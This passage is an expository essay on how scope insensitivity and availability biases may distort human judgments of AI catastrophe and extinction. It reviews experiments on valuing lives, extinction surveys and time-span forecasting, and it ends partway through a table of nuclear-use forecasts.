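# Scope insensitivity and the limits of imagination in expert judgments of AI catastrophe

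## What is being judged, and how a bias in it could be shown

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency of a judgment to change too little when the size of the thing judged changes. Separately, people tend to judge an event more probable the more easily they can recall or picture it. Both tendencies may affect forecasts of AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by artificial intelligence that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. AI researchers, practised forecasters and members of the public have given widely differing probabilities for such an event. No such event has happened, so these estimates depend heavily on judgment.

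### Probability, loss and scope

An estimate of AI catastrophe combines a probability with a size of loss, and multiplying the two gives the expected loss. A 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 820 million, gives an expected loss of 8.2 million lives. A 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone gives the same expected loss, because the loss is ten times larger and the probability ten times smaller. If several outcomes are possible, the total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from each.

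Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, use this calculation as a benchmark for how a society might rank its priorities. They also point to alternatives, including theories that permit risk aversion and a "lexical" precautionary principle, which puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of any quantity of lesser benefits. Moral theories also disagree about what counts as part of the loss. If it includes everything humanity might have gone on to do, the extinction gamble above becomes far worse than the other. So a person who departs from a simple count of lives has not necessarily made a mistake.

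Scope, the quantity that ought to matter to a judgment, enters in three places:

- The number of lives at stake bears on how bad the event would be.
- The time span bears on how probable it is. A catastrophe by 2100 must be at least as probable as one by 2050, since the longer period contains the shorter. At a steady risk of 0.1% a year, the total is about 1% over ten years and about 7% over seventy-five.
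- The severity threshold also bears on probability, in the other direction. Any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity, so extinction cannot be more probable than the loss of at least a tenth.

Scope insensitivity can therefore bias judgments in either direction. When people value lives, it makes the larger loss seem too small. When they estimate the probability of an event over different time spans, it pulls the short-run and long-run figures together, so if the short-run figure is sound, the long-run figure will be too low. It also pulls together the probabilities of catastrophes of different severity, but the worse catastrophe should have the lower probability, so a forecaster with a sound figure for the lesser one will put extinction too high. So the same error could lead one person to underrate how bad extinction would be and overrate how likely it is.

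### Recall and imagination

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, or their availability. This usually works, since common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but other things also affect how easily we remember something. For example, most people think that more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, but the reverse is true. People search their memory by first letters, so "road" comes to mind more quickly than "car".

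Sometimes a person has no examples to remember and has to make them up. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, which Tversky and Kahneman published the following year, calls the resulting errors "biases of imaginability" and demonstrates one with a counting problem. They asked people how many different committees could be formed from a group of ten. The answer is 45 for committees of two and also for committees of eight, because each choice of eight members leaves out a different pair. The median guesses were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. People guessed higher for committees of two, which are easier to picture because ten people can split into five separate pairs but cannot form even two separate groups of eight.

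Tversky and Kahneman treated imaginability as one branch of availability. For AI catastrophe it helps to separate imagination from recall, because they can bias a judgment in opposite directions. No one can recall an AI extinction, so a person who relies on recall will tend to find it improbable. But films have made one version of it very easy to picture, so a person who relies on imagination may find it probable. Imaginability alone can also lead to either error. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a risky expedition, which can look extremely dangerous if its possible disasters are vividly listed, whatever the real odds. The risk can also be grossly underestimated if some dangers are hard to conceive of. Similarly, a forecaster of AI risk might give too much weight to armed robots and none to a route to disaster that nobody has yet described.

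These errors can also offset each other, which makes them hard to detect. Someone who doubles the probability because of a film and halves the loss because large numbers leave them unmoved arrives at the correct expected loss, so their overall level of concern would look reasonable.

### The 2008 chapter that applied these findings to extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, applied this psychology to global catastrophes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He reviewed experiments on availability, scope neglect, anchoring, overconfidence and several other errors, and considered how each might affect a person's thinking about human extinction. Very little of the evidence concerned extinction. Most of the inferences from the experiments to extinction were his own, and he drew some more cautiously than others.

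On availability, he drew on research about flood plains, where people tend to treat the floods they have recently lived through as an upper limit on what could happen. He inferred that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. (A footnote mentions the Toba supereruption of about 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before writing, so no one remembers it.) The research covered only floods, so his claim about extinction is a reasonable guess, and he worded it as one.

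Yudkowsky had less direct evidence for his argument about fiction. Experiments on anchoring had shown that seeing an irrelevant number just before a question pulls people's estimates towards it, and he reasoned that a whole film should have a stronger effect. He noticed that journalists writing about AI cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries, and thought they were treating the story as something that had happened once and so might happen again. He called this generalisation from fictional evidence. His account plausibly explains how a film could supply the missing example that availability needs, but he cited no experiment in which watching a film changed anyone's forecast about AI.

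Yudkowsky had better evidence for scope neglect, including the well-known survey in which people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. In one of the studies that involved human deaths, researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water roughly 600-fold, and the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold. Yudkowsky concluded that if a prospective disaster grew from 10 million deaths to 100 million, people would not become ten times as determined to stop it. He may well be right, but the studies measured willingness to pay, so at most they support a claim about how much people care. They don't show whether anyone's *probability* of catastrophe is too high or too low.

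The chapter's boldest claim is that catastrophes much larger than any in recorded history trigger a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would be horrified by the destruction of Paris calmly discuss the death of everyone. Yudkowsky called this "only an anecdotal observation" and said that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks. There is now, and it includes five studies by Coleman and colleagues, run in the United States and China.

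Yudkowsky wrote that researchers had already tested the obvious alternative explanations and found the results robust, but this was before psychology's large replication projects of the 2010s, so each effect has to be checked separately. The evidence that experts share these errors comes from other fields. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that experienced researchers make the same errors "when they think intuitively", and their examples were people trained in statistics, including research psychologists who put too much faith in small samples. This doesn't establish whether AI researchers do something similar when they estimate the risk from AI.

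### Accuracy tests and coherence tests

Bias in forecasts of AI catastrophe is hard to find with the obvious method, an accuracy test, which compares people's answers with what happened. Such a test needs many outcomes. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. An extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and a catastrophe with survivors would provide only one data point, after the forecasts were needed.

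Humanity's continued survival also provides little evidence about which forecasts are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction over the next century at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and both spread the risk evenly. The first gives humanity a 99.9% chance of surviving the next decade, and the second gives it a 99.0% chance. If humanity survives the decade, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.01 to 1.

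*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The natural proxy is skill on questions that resolve within a few years, but so far it has been of little use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), written by the tournament's organisers, acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

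That leaves coherence tests, which check whether answers are consistent with one another and don't require knowing the truth. A single person fails such a test by giving human extinction from AI a higher probability than the loss of at least a tenth of humanity to AI. A group can fail even if no member has said anything inconsistent. If a random half of a large panel averages 3% for extinction by 2050, and the other half averages 2% for extinction by 2100, the panel is incoherent unless the gap is due to chance.

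Equal answers are harder to interpret. A forecaster who gives 3% for both 2050 and 2100 has broken no rule of probability, but has implied that there is no added risk between those dates. Someone might believe that, perhaps because they expect the danger to arrive early and then pass. The researcher has to ask about the forecaster's reasons before treating equal answers as evidence of bias.

Another kind of coherence test changes something that should not affect people's answers and checks whether the answers change. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune spin before asking them what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. This difference shows that the wheel influenced the answers, whatever the correct percentage was, though telling which group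 came closer would require knowing that percentage.

Real cases are harder to interpret than the wheel. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some of their 568 American participants a lesson of ten to fifteen minutes in calculating expected value, with examples such as a volcano that probably will not erupt. The median estimate of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 12% among people who had no lesson and 5% among those who had one. The size of the gap suggests that lay estimates are easily changed. But the lesson included practice in judging likelihoods, so it may have improved the answers, or it may have put improbable events in people's minds. The same problem affects any experiment that shows people a vivid account of AI disaster. If their estimates go up, the cause may be the vividness, or they may have learned of a danger they had never considered, in which case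 they *should* raise their estimates.

Coherence is a weak standard. A forecaster who gives AI extinction 0.01% by 2050 and 0.02% by 2100 is coherent, and so is one who gives 20% and 40%. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a gambler who believes that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. His probabilities can be consistent with each other and still contradict his own belief that one toss doesn't affect the next. For judged probabilities to count as rational, they wrote, "internal consistency is not enough". Still, coherence seems to be some evidence of accuracy. *How generalizable is good judgment?* compared superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accuracy on short-range questions, with less accurate forecasters and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. The superforecasters did as well as the others or better on tests of consistency and coherence.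 But their accuracy could be measured, and the link may or may not hold for forecasts about the end of the century.

The size of an estimate is poor evidence of bias. In the first survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Critics could attribute the higher figure to disaster films and the lower one to the lack of any precedent. Both explanations would sound just as convincing if the true risk were 1% or 50%.

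Yudkowsky closed his chapter with a warning about accusing others of bias. He wrote that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble at least one known psychological error. Estimating the yearly chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record, even if a reader would call a novel about such a strike apocalyptic and immature. He advised anyone who suspects another person of bias to look for that person's factual errors first, and to drop the psychology if there are none. This works well for asteroids but less well for AI catastrophe, which has no historical record and on which two forecasters can agree about every known fact and still give probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

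## How people value larger losses, up to human extinction

### The bird survey

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity comes from a survey at two shopping malls in and near Atlanta. In May and June 1991, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked about 1,200 shoppers how much their households would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for wire nets to keep migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each shopper randomly received one of three questionnaires, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save each year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

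These averages leave out 29% of the answers, mostly from people who gave no number or who objected to paying on principle. A more serious problem is that the questionnaires also described the losses as much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the region's 8.5 million birds. Anyone who went by the percentages saw a small loss in every version. And someone who cares more about the survival of the flock than about each bird could reasonably pay the same to prevent any of these losses. So the shoppers may have ignored the number of birds, or noticed it and thought it didn't matter much.

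### Why a larger number might not feel larger

Kahneman and two colleagues later suggested that people who read the questionnaire picture a single exhausted bird coated in oil and decide what they would pay to prevent that. If this is right, the number of birds should have almost no effect on their offers, because they picture the same bird whether the number is 2,000 or 200,000.

Another explanation is that people seem unable to multiply the sympathy they feel for one victim by the number of victims. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) reviewed experiments in which people felt most for victims they could see or easily imagine, especially one person shown alone. When there are very many victims, people may even suppress their sympathy because it would overwhelm them. The psychologist Paul Slovic, a co-author, has proposed that total concern can therefore *fall*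 as the number of victims rises. This "collapse of compassion" is a stronger claim than that each extra victim adds less concern, since it means people might do less for a thousand victims than for one.

Diminishing sensitivity makes the most precise prediction. People notice a change in brightness relative to the light that is already there, so a lamp that transforms a dark room makes no visible difference in sunshine. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, argued that people respond to deaths in a similar way, and called this psychophysical numbing. Research on the senses describes such responses with a power function:

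value = N^a

Here N is the number of lives and a is an exponent that researchers estimate from people's answers. If a is 1, every life counts the same, and if a is between 0 and 1, each further death adds less than the one before. At a = 0.5, the value is the square root of the number of deaths, so 100 deaths have a value of 10 and 10,000 deaths have a value of 100, which means that a hundred times as many deaths feel ten times as bad.

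Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. Judged size grew as the death toll raised to the power of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. (They give the figure as three times, but that would need an exponent of 0.5.) When the experimenters presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, making the judgments almost proportional to the number of deaths. The exponent therefore depends heavily on how the numbers are presented.

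The bird survey showed less sensitivity to scale than any of these results. A rise from $80 to $88 for a hundredfold increase in birds implies an exponent of about 0.02, which fits the idea that people respond to a single mental picture better than it fits diminishing sensitivity. An exponent of 0.5 would make the death of all 8.2 billion people feel about 29 times as bad as the death of 10 million, although it is 820 times as many deaths. This is an extrapolation, and responses to billions of deaths may not follow a curve fitted to smaller numbers.

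### The economists' reply

Economists call questionnaires like the one about birds contingent valuation surveys. Governments use them to put a price on things that nobody buys or sells, such as clean rivers. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, a great deal of money depended on whether courts would trust these surveys. The US ocean agency, NOAA, convened a panel on the question, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Desvousges and Kahneman were among the researchers who testified to the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies, according to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a 1997 review by the economist Richard Carson.

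Carson reviewed the formal tests of scope insensitivity and defended the method. The defenders' main reply is that in many well-designed surveys, people do offer to pay more when they are offered more. On this view, a form that takes shoppers about ten minutes is a poor test of what careful surveys can do. Smith and Osborne (1996), in *Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?*, added that the result of any single test depends a good deal on the researcher's assumptions about how payments should vary. They recommended combining many studies in a meta-analysis and demonstrated this with surveys about visibility in national parks.

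But as Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) pointed out in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, passing the usual test shows only that the difference between two groups is statistically significant, not that it is big enough. If the shoppers had offered an average of $80 for 2,000 birds and $120 for 200,000, a large enough survey would have passed, even though the exponent would be only about 0.09. Desvousges and colleagues went through the studies that had run scope tests and found only three that let them judge whether the response was large enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) published a rebuttal, and much of the disagreement is about what the NOAA panel meant when it asked for adequate responsiveness.

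More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Lopes and Kipperberg, in *Diagnosing insensitivity to scope in contingent valuation* (2020), asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four sizes. Their first analysis was ambiguous, and the only significant difference involved the very large spill. The economist Jerry Hausman has given up on this survey method. The OECD reports his view that respondents "invent their answers on the fly", along with several published replies.

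The reply refutes the claim that people *always* ignore scope. It is weaker evidence that they respond in proportion, and strict proportion would be odd to expect from people with household budgets, since a family that offered $25 a year for 2,000 birds would have to offer $2,500 for 200,000. Payments are therefore a poor guide to how people weigh very large losses, and experiments with direct questions about saving lives are a better guide.

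### Saving the same number from a larger group

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three such experiments, all with students. In the first, 54 students imagined being an official in a small developing country and compared pairs of programmes. Two programmes would each supply clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Students compared each of these with programmes for roads or jobs, but not with each other. On a scale from −6 to 6, they favoured the refugees slightly more when the camp was small (an average of 0.45) than when it was large (−0.20). Later, when the researchers asked directly whether it was better to save lives in the smaller or the larger camp, 44% chose the smaller and 14% the larger.

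The second experiment concerned a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. Students rated the benefit of sending it at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These comparisons exclude students who believed the plane would save more people in a small camp, since preferring small camps would have made sense for them.

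In the third experiment, students decided how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to earn a $10 million grant. About 65% required more lives saved for diseases that killed more people. Among them, the median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% set the same requirement for every disease, with a median of 100 lives. The researchers then told all the students how many lives each treatment would save and had them rank the three treatments together. Only about 16% ranked them by the proportion of victims saved, and the largest group ranked them by the number saved.

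Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured each effect with partial eta squared, the share of variation in the answers, from 0 to 1, that camp size accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The plane experiment replicated twice, with effects of 0.62 and 0.24, against 0.55 in the original. The first experiment failed to replicate all three times. Each time, people preferred to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp, the opposite of the original result. These effects were 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, against 0.14 in the original. The reversal was clear and consistent, and it is hard to see why it would happen if the original finding came from a deep feature of human perception.

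Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including how people compare the options and whether they put their own country first. The wording of the questions may also matter. In the plane experiment, students read that the plane would raise the share of the camp's need that was met from 5% to 50% in a small camp, or from 5% to 7% in a large one. In the first experiment, students saw only the size of the camp, and they could just as easily have taken a larger camp as a sign of greater need. Numbing therefore seems to depend on people seeing a proportion, as the shoppers in Atlanta did.

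### One victim or many

Another well-known finding, that a single identified victim moves people more than a group does, failed to replicate in a larger study. Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that people offered nearly 50% more for the treatment of one sick child when they knew who the child was, but that identifying the children didn't raise offers for a group of eight. Some of the conditions in their study had fewer than thirty participants. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment with about 2,000 Americans and found no such effect. Average willingness to contribute was rated 2.75 for one identified child, 2.85 for one unidentified child, 2.72 for eight identified children and 2.70 for eight unidentified children.

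The wider literature also gives the effect little support. Majumder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 41 results on identified victims that found an average correlation of only 0.05. When other researchers later corrected it for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002. Majumder and colleagues also list studies in which people gave more when there were more victims.

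These failures count against the collapse of compassion, so the single sick child is not a sound explanation for apathy about human extinction. They are consistent with scope insensitivity, since people in the large replication were no more willing to contribute for eight children than for one.

In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) scanned the brains of 25 people, nearly all British, as they read 200 short headlines about real people in danger. The number in danger ranged from one to tens of thousands, and participants then learned whether those people had lived or died. In other trials, participants risked losing lottery credits. Brain activity rose with the number of credits at risk. When the lives at risk were in Britain, activity in several brain regions, including some involved in thinking about other people, fell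 as the number of lives grew. For lives abroad, activity in many brain regions was low for one person, higher for moderate numbers and low again above 500.

This seems to favour the collapse of compassion, but other results from the same participants count against it. In a separate task, they imagined being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several flood-protection projects. They gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in Britain and about £76,000 to save 10,812. That is strong scope insensitivity, partly because of the £100,000 limit, but spending still rose. The difference between the brain's response to deaths and its response to survivals also grew with the number of victims. The response that fell was to news of danger, before participants knew the outcome, and it may have more to do with how easily people can imagine a crowd than with how much they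 care about it. The researchers collected the data in 2019 from a small, young and mostly left-leaning group, and they chose their test of the pattern for lives abroad after looking at the results. They advise caution about the spending results until a larger study replicates them.

A small prompt can also make people more responsive to numbers. In unit asking, a fundraiser first asks what someone would give to help one person, and then what they would give to help the whole group. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, tested this with hypothetical donations towards Christmas presents for 20 poor children. People asked only about the whole group offered an average of $47, while those first asked about one child offered an average of $90 for the group. The first question may make people think about the number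 of children, or it may give them a figure to build on. Either way, the near doubling suggests that the $47 didn't reflect a settled view of what 20 children deserve.

### Extinction compared with near-extinction

In all of these experiments, the larger loss differs from the smaller one only in amount. Human extinction is different because it also ends the possibility of recovery. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because killing everyone would prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

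Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They changed 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible, and asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

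Other participants answered one of four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population but not from extinction. In the last, the "utopia" version, survivors and their descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

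| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Loss of fertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, but their answer doesn't show scope insensitivity, at least to deaths. With today's population, going from no catastrophe to 80% dead adds about 6.6 billion deaths, and going from 80% to 100% adds about 1.6 billion. Someone who gives every living person equal weight will therefore say that the first step is bigger. Someone with psychophysical numbing will say the same, by a wider margin. At a = 0.5, the first 80% of deaths account for 89% of the total badness. Because both people give the same answer, the basic question can't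 be used to distinguish them. It tests whether people count the lost future as part of the loss.

Schubert and colleagues think people overlook the long-term loss from extinction partly because they feel so strongly for the victims. They intended the zebra and fertility versions of the question to weaken that feeling, and more people in Britain found extinction uniquely bad in those versions. In the United States, the fertility version made no significant difference. Another possible explanation for the zebra result is that people value zebras mainly as a species and humans mainly as individuals, which would be a difference in values even if philosophers disagree with it.

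The reminder is more informative. Only four sentences were needed to raise the British share from 23% to 50%, which suggests that many people given the basic question hadn't thought about the future at all. Some may also have assumed that a world that had lost 80% of its people would never recover, which the reminder contradicted. Others may have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted. Even so, half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still thought the first step was worse after reading it.

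The utopia version is weaker evidence of what people overlook, because it changes the facts. If the future will be wonderful for a very long time, extinction is a much greater loss. The result does show that most people aren't indifferent to the future as such, and will give it great weight if they believe it will be good.

The last column covers a small group that Schubert and colleagues recruited through social media groups about existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They kept only people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. On the basic question, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad. These people had probably met Parfit's argument before, and may have joined the cause because they agreed with it, so the result can't show that knowing more about the risks changes what people value.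 They also weren't a sample of AI researchers.

### How likely extinction must be to come first

How much people would do to prevent extinction depends only partly on how bad they think it would be. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median answer was 30% in their first American survey and 40% in China. Most participants (71% in the United States and 64% in China) set this threshold above their own estimate of the likelihood of extinction. The median estimates were 5% and 15%, respectively.

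About two-thirds of participants in each country said extinction would be bad, and 92% of the Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. They guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk and thought it should spend 11%. But when Coleman and colleagues had a second group of Americans rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

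The required likelihoods are very high when measured in expected deaths. A 30% chance of human extinction means almost 2.5 billion expected deaths. A 0.012% chance means about one million, the same as the certain death of everyone in a city of that size.

Coleman and colleagues used a version of unit asking to make people notice this. They divided 1,000 Americans into two groups and asked one group to imagine a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and to say how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Then both groups answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The median answer was 20% in the group that saw only this question and 9.5% in the group that had considered the city first.

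That is a large change in the right direction, since people should require a lower likelihood for the whole world than they do for a city. But the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so the expected loss matches the certain loss of the city at a likelihood of only 0.012%, and 9.5% is still nearly 800 times that. People seem to have learned from the question that extinction is worse than losing a city, without getting much sense of how much worse.

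The city question also made no clear difference to people's priorities. Both groups chose between reducing extinction risk and spending on healthcare, education, law and order, transport or homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favours the other issue) to 3 (strongly favours reducing extinction risk). The averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Priorities were similar even though the share of people whose required likelihood was above their own estimate was 75% without the question and 63% with it.

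In the other experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave participants a lesson in expected value, then told them to apply the method explicitly to the remaining questions. The median likelihood of extinction that participants required for it to come first hardly moved, from 22% to 20%, even though multiplying a small probability by a huge loss could justify a much lower threshold. The lesson mainly lowered their estimates of how likely extinction was, so the share who considered it too unlikely to come first rose from 61% to 77%. Their priorities were almost identical to those of people who had no lesson, at −0.69 and −0.68.

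Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, and that people don't base them on likelihood and badness. The second claim looks right, but a difference between the two experiments makes the first doubtful. People who received neither the city question nor the lesson averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later, on what appears to be the same scale. That gap is about twelve times the effect of the city question. The order of the questions may have caused it. In the first experiment, people chose their priorities just after reading about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, and before estimating how likely extinction was. In the second, they had already given an estimate. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments, so this explanation is a guess, but the gap suggests that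 priorities can shift considerably for reasons the researchers weren't testing.

### Mistakes or values?

Several of these answers are defensible. Someone may think that morality is mainly about people who exist or will exist anyway, and that people who never come into being lose nothing. On that view, the first step in Parfit's comparison is the bigger one. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people lean this way, or at least don't hold the opposite view. Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when a new happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. People who gave higher answers were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad. People also judged extinction to be worse the better they expected the future to be, with a correlation of 0.51. Both patterns are what we would expect if people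 were applying values and beliefs they actually hold.

A preference for people now alive is a much weaker defense of the required likelihoods, because an extinction in the next few decades would kill billions of the people it favors. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine this preference rigorously, and suggest that people may care more about relieving present suffering than about safeguarding the future. That could explain why healthcare and poverty rank so high. But someone who puts the living first still needs a reason to set aside a 5% or 10% chance that everyone alive will be killed.

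The better defence is that a priority should depend on what the effort would achieve. Governments know how to build hospitals, but few people could name a policy that would reliably make extinction less likely. A voter who believes the risk is 5% and that no affordable programme would change it has a good reason to choose hospitals. But cutting a 5% risk by just one-hundredth, to 4.95%, would save an expected 4.1 million lives. To justify that choice, the voter has to think the programme would achieve even less than that or cost a great deal. Two-thirds of the participants in Coleman and colleagues' last experiment thought society could meaningfully reduce the risk, but nobody asked them by how much.

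Some philosophers also refuse to add lives together. Dickert and colleagues mention John Taurek, who argued that someone who can save either one person or fifty should flip a coin to give each person an equal chance. Few people in these experiments seem to think like Taurek. When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues presented three treatments side by side, participants most often ranked them by the number of lives saved. Someone who ignores the number in one question but uses it in the next probably didn't notice at first that it mattered.

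Checking whether people's answers are consistent is a firmer test than any of these, because it doesn't depend on which moral theory is right. In the first American survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In the same survey, 71% gave answers implying that extinction wasn't likely enough to be the very highest priority. These add up to 134%, so at least 34% of participants gave both answers. No view about future people, risk or the usefulness of government programmes makes those answers consistent. Most likely, people agreed with the general statement because extinction sounds terrible, and then, when they next had to give a percentage, chose one that sounded high enough to be alarming.

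## How probability estimates respond to time spans, severity and answer formats

### Forgetting the time span

A probability estimate can be scope-insensitive if the forecaster forgets what period it covers. In early 2012, many people wondered whether the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would fall. His regime had well-armed supporters and powerful regional allies, but soldiers were deserting in large numbers and the fighting had reached the capital. A forecaster might find these arguments evenly balanced and settle on 50%. But the arguments are the same whether the question is about the next day or the next two years, so a forecaster who only weighs them will give the same answer to both.

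The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner used this example in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explain the mistake in more detail in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. People naturally judge how strongly something tends towards an outcome, such as how aggressive a government is, without reference to any period. They convert that judgment into a probability for the first period they consider, then raise it too little for longer periods.

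The Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters that won a series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, tested whether time spans affect probability estimates. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes how the project won by putting its best performers each year into elite teams of "superforecasters". The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked one random group of superforecasters how likely Assad was to fall within three months, and another group how likely he was to fall within six. They did the same with the project's ordinary forecasters. Kahneman expected the time span to make no difference, just as the number of birds had made almost no difference to the shoppers in Atlanta.

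He was right about the ordinary forecasters, who gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. The superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

A simple benchmark for these answers assumes that the risk stays constant. If the chance of a fall in three months is p, the chance that Assad survives three months is 1 − p, and the chance that he survives two such periods in a row is (1 − p)^2. So the chance that he falls within six months is:

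1 − (1 − p)^2

This gives 64% for the ordinary forecasters and 28% for the superforecasters. The ordinary forecasters' answers were 23 points below their figure, and the superforecasters' were four points below theirs. Taken literally, the ordinary forecasters' answers meant that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three if it survived the first.

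Someone could defend even that, by arguing that Assad would either collapse at once or recover. But no one forecaster had to hold such a view, because each saw only one version of the question, and it is more likely that they ignored the time span. The example is also unusually extreme. In the other cases that Mellers and her colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters responded to the time span, though less than they should have. (Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the superforecasters' lower figures also came closer to the truth, but this is only one event.)

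### Forecasts over decades

Tetlock and colleagues also had data from a much longer test. In 1988, Tetlock had asked 13 forecasters which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 forecasters the same question, and also which borders would change. The answers were known by 2022. This test was easier than the one about Assad because each forecaster gave answers for all three periods and the instructions reminded them that the total risk can never go down as the period gets longer.

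The forecasters raised their estimates by an average of 4 percentage points when the period grew from 5 to 10 years, and by another 8 when it grew from 10 to 25. But when their five-year estimate was 10% or more, most of their estimates for longer periods were lower than constant risk would imply. Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists in nuclear proliferation came closest to the constant-risk rule and made the more accurate forecasts about proliferation. This is weak evidence that sensitivity to time is associated with accuracy, because there were few specialists and a regression found no significant link between expertise and following the rule.

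The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This question is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe than the others, since no one had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The table compares each group's average answers with those its ten-year figure would imply if the yearly risk stayed constant.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
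|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
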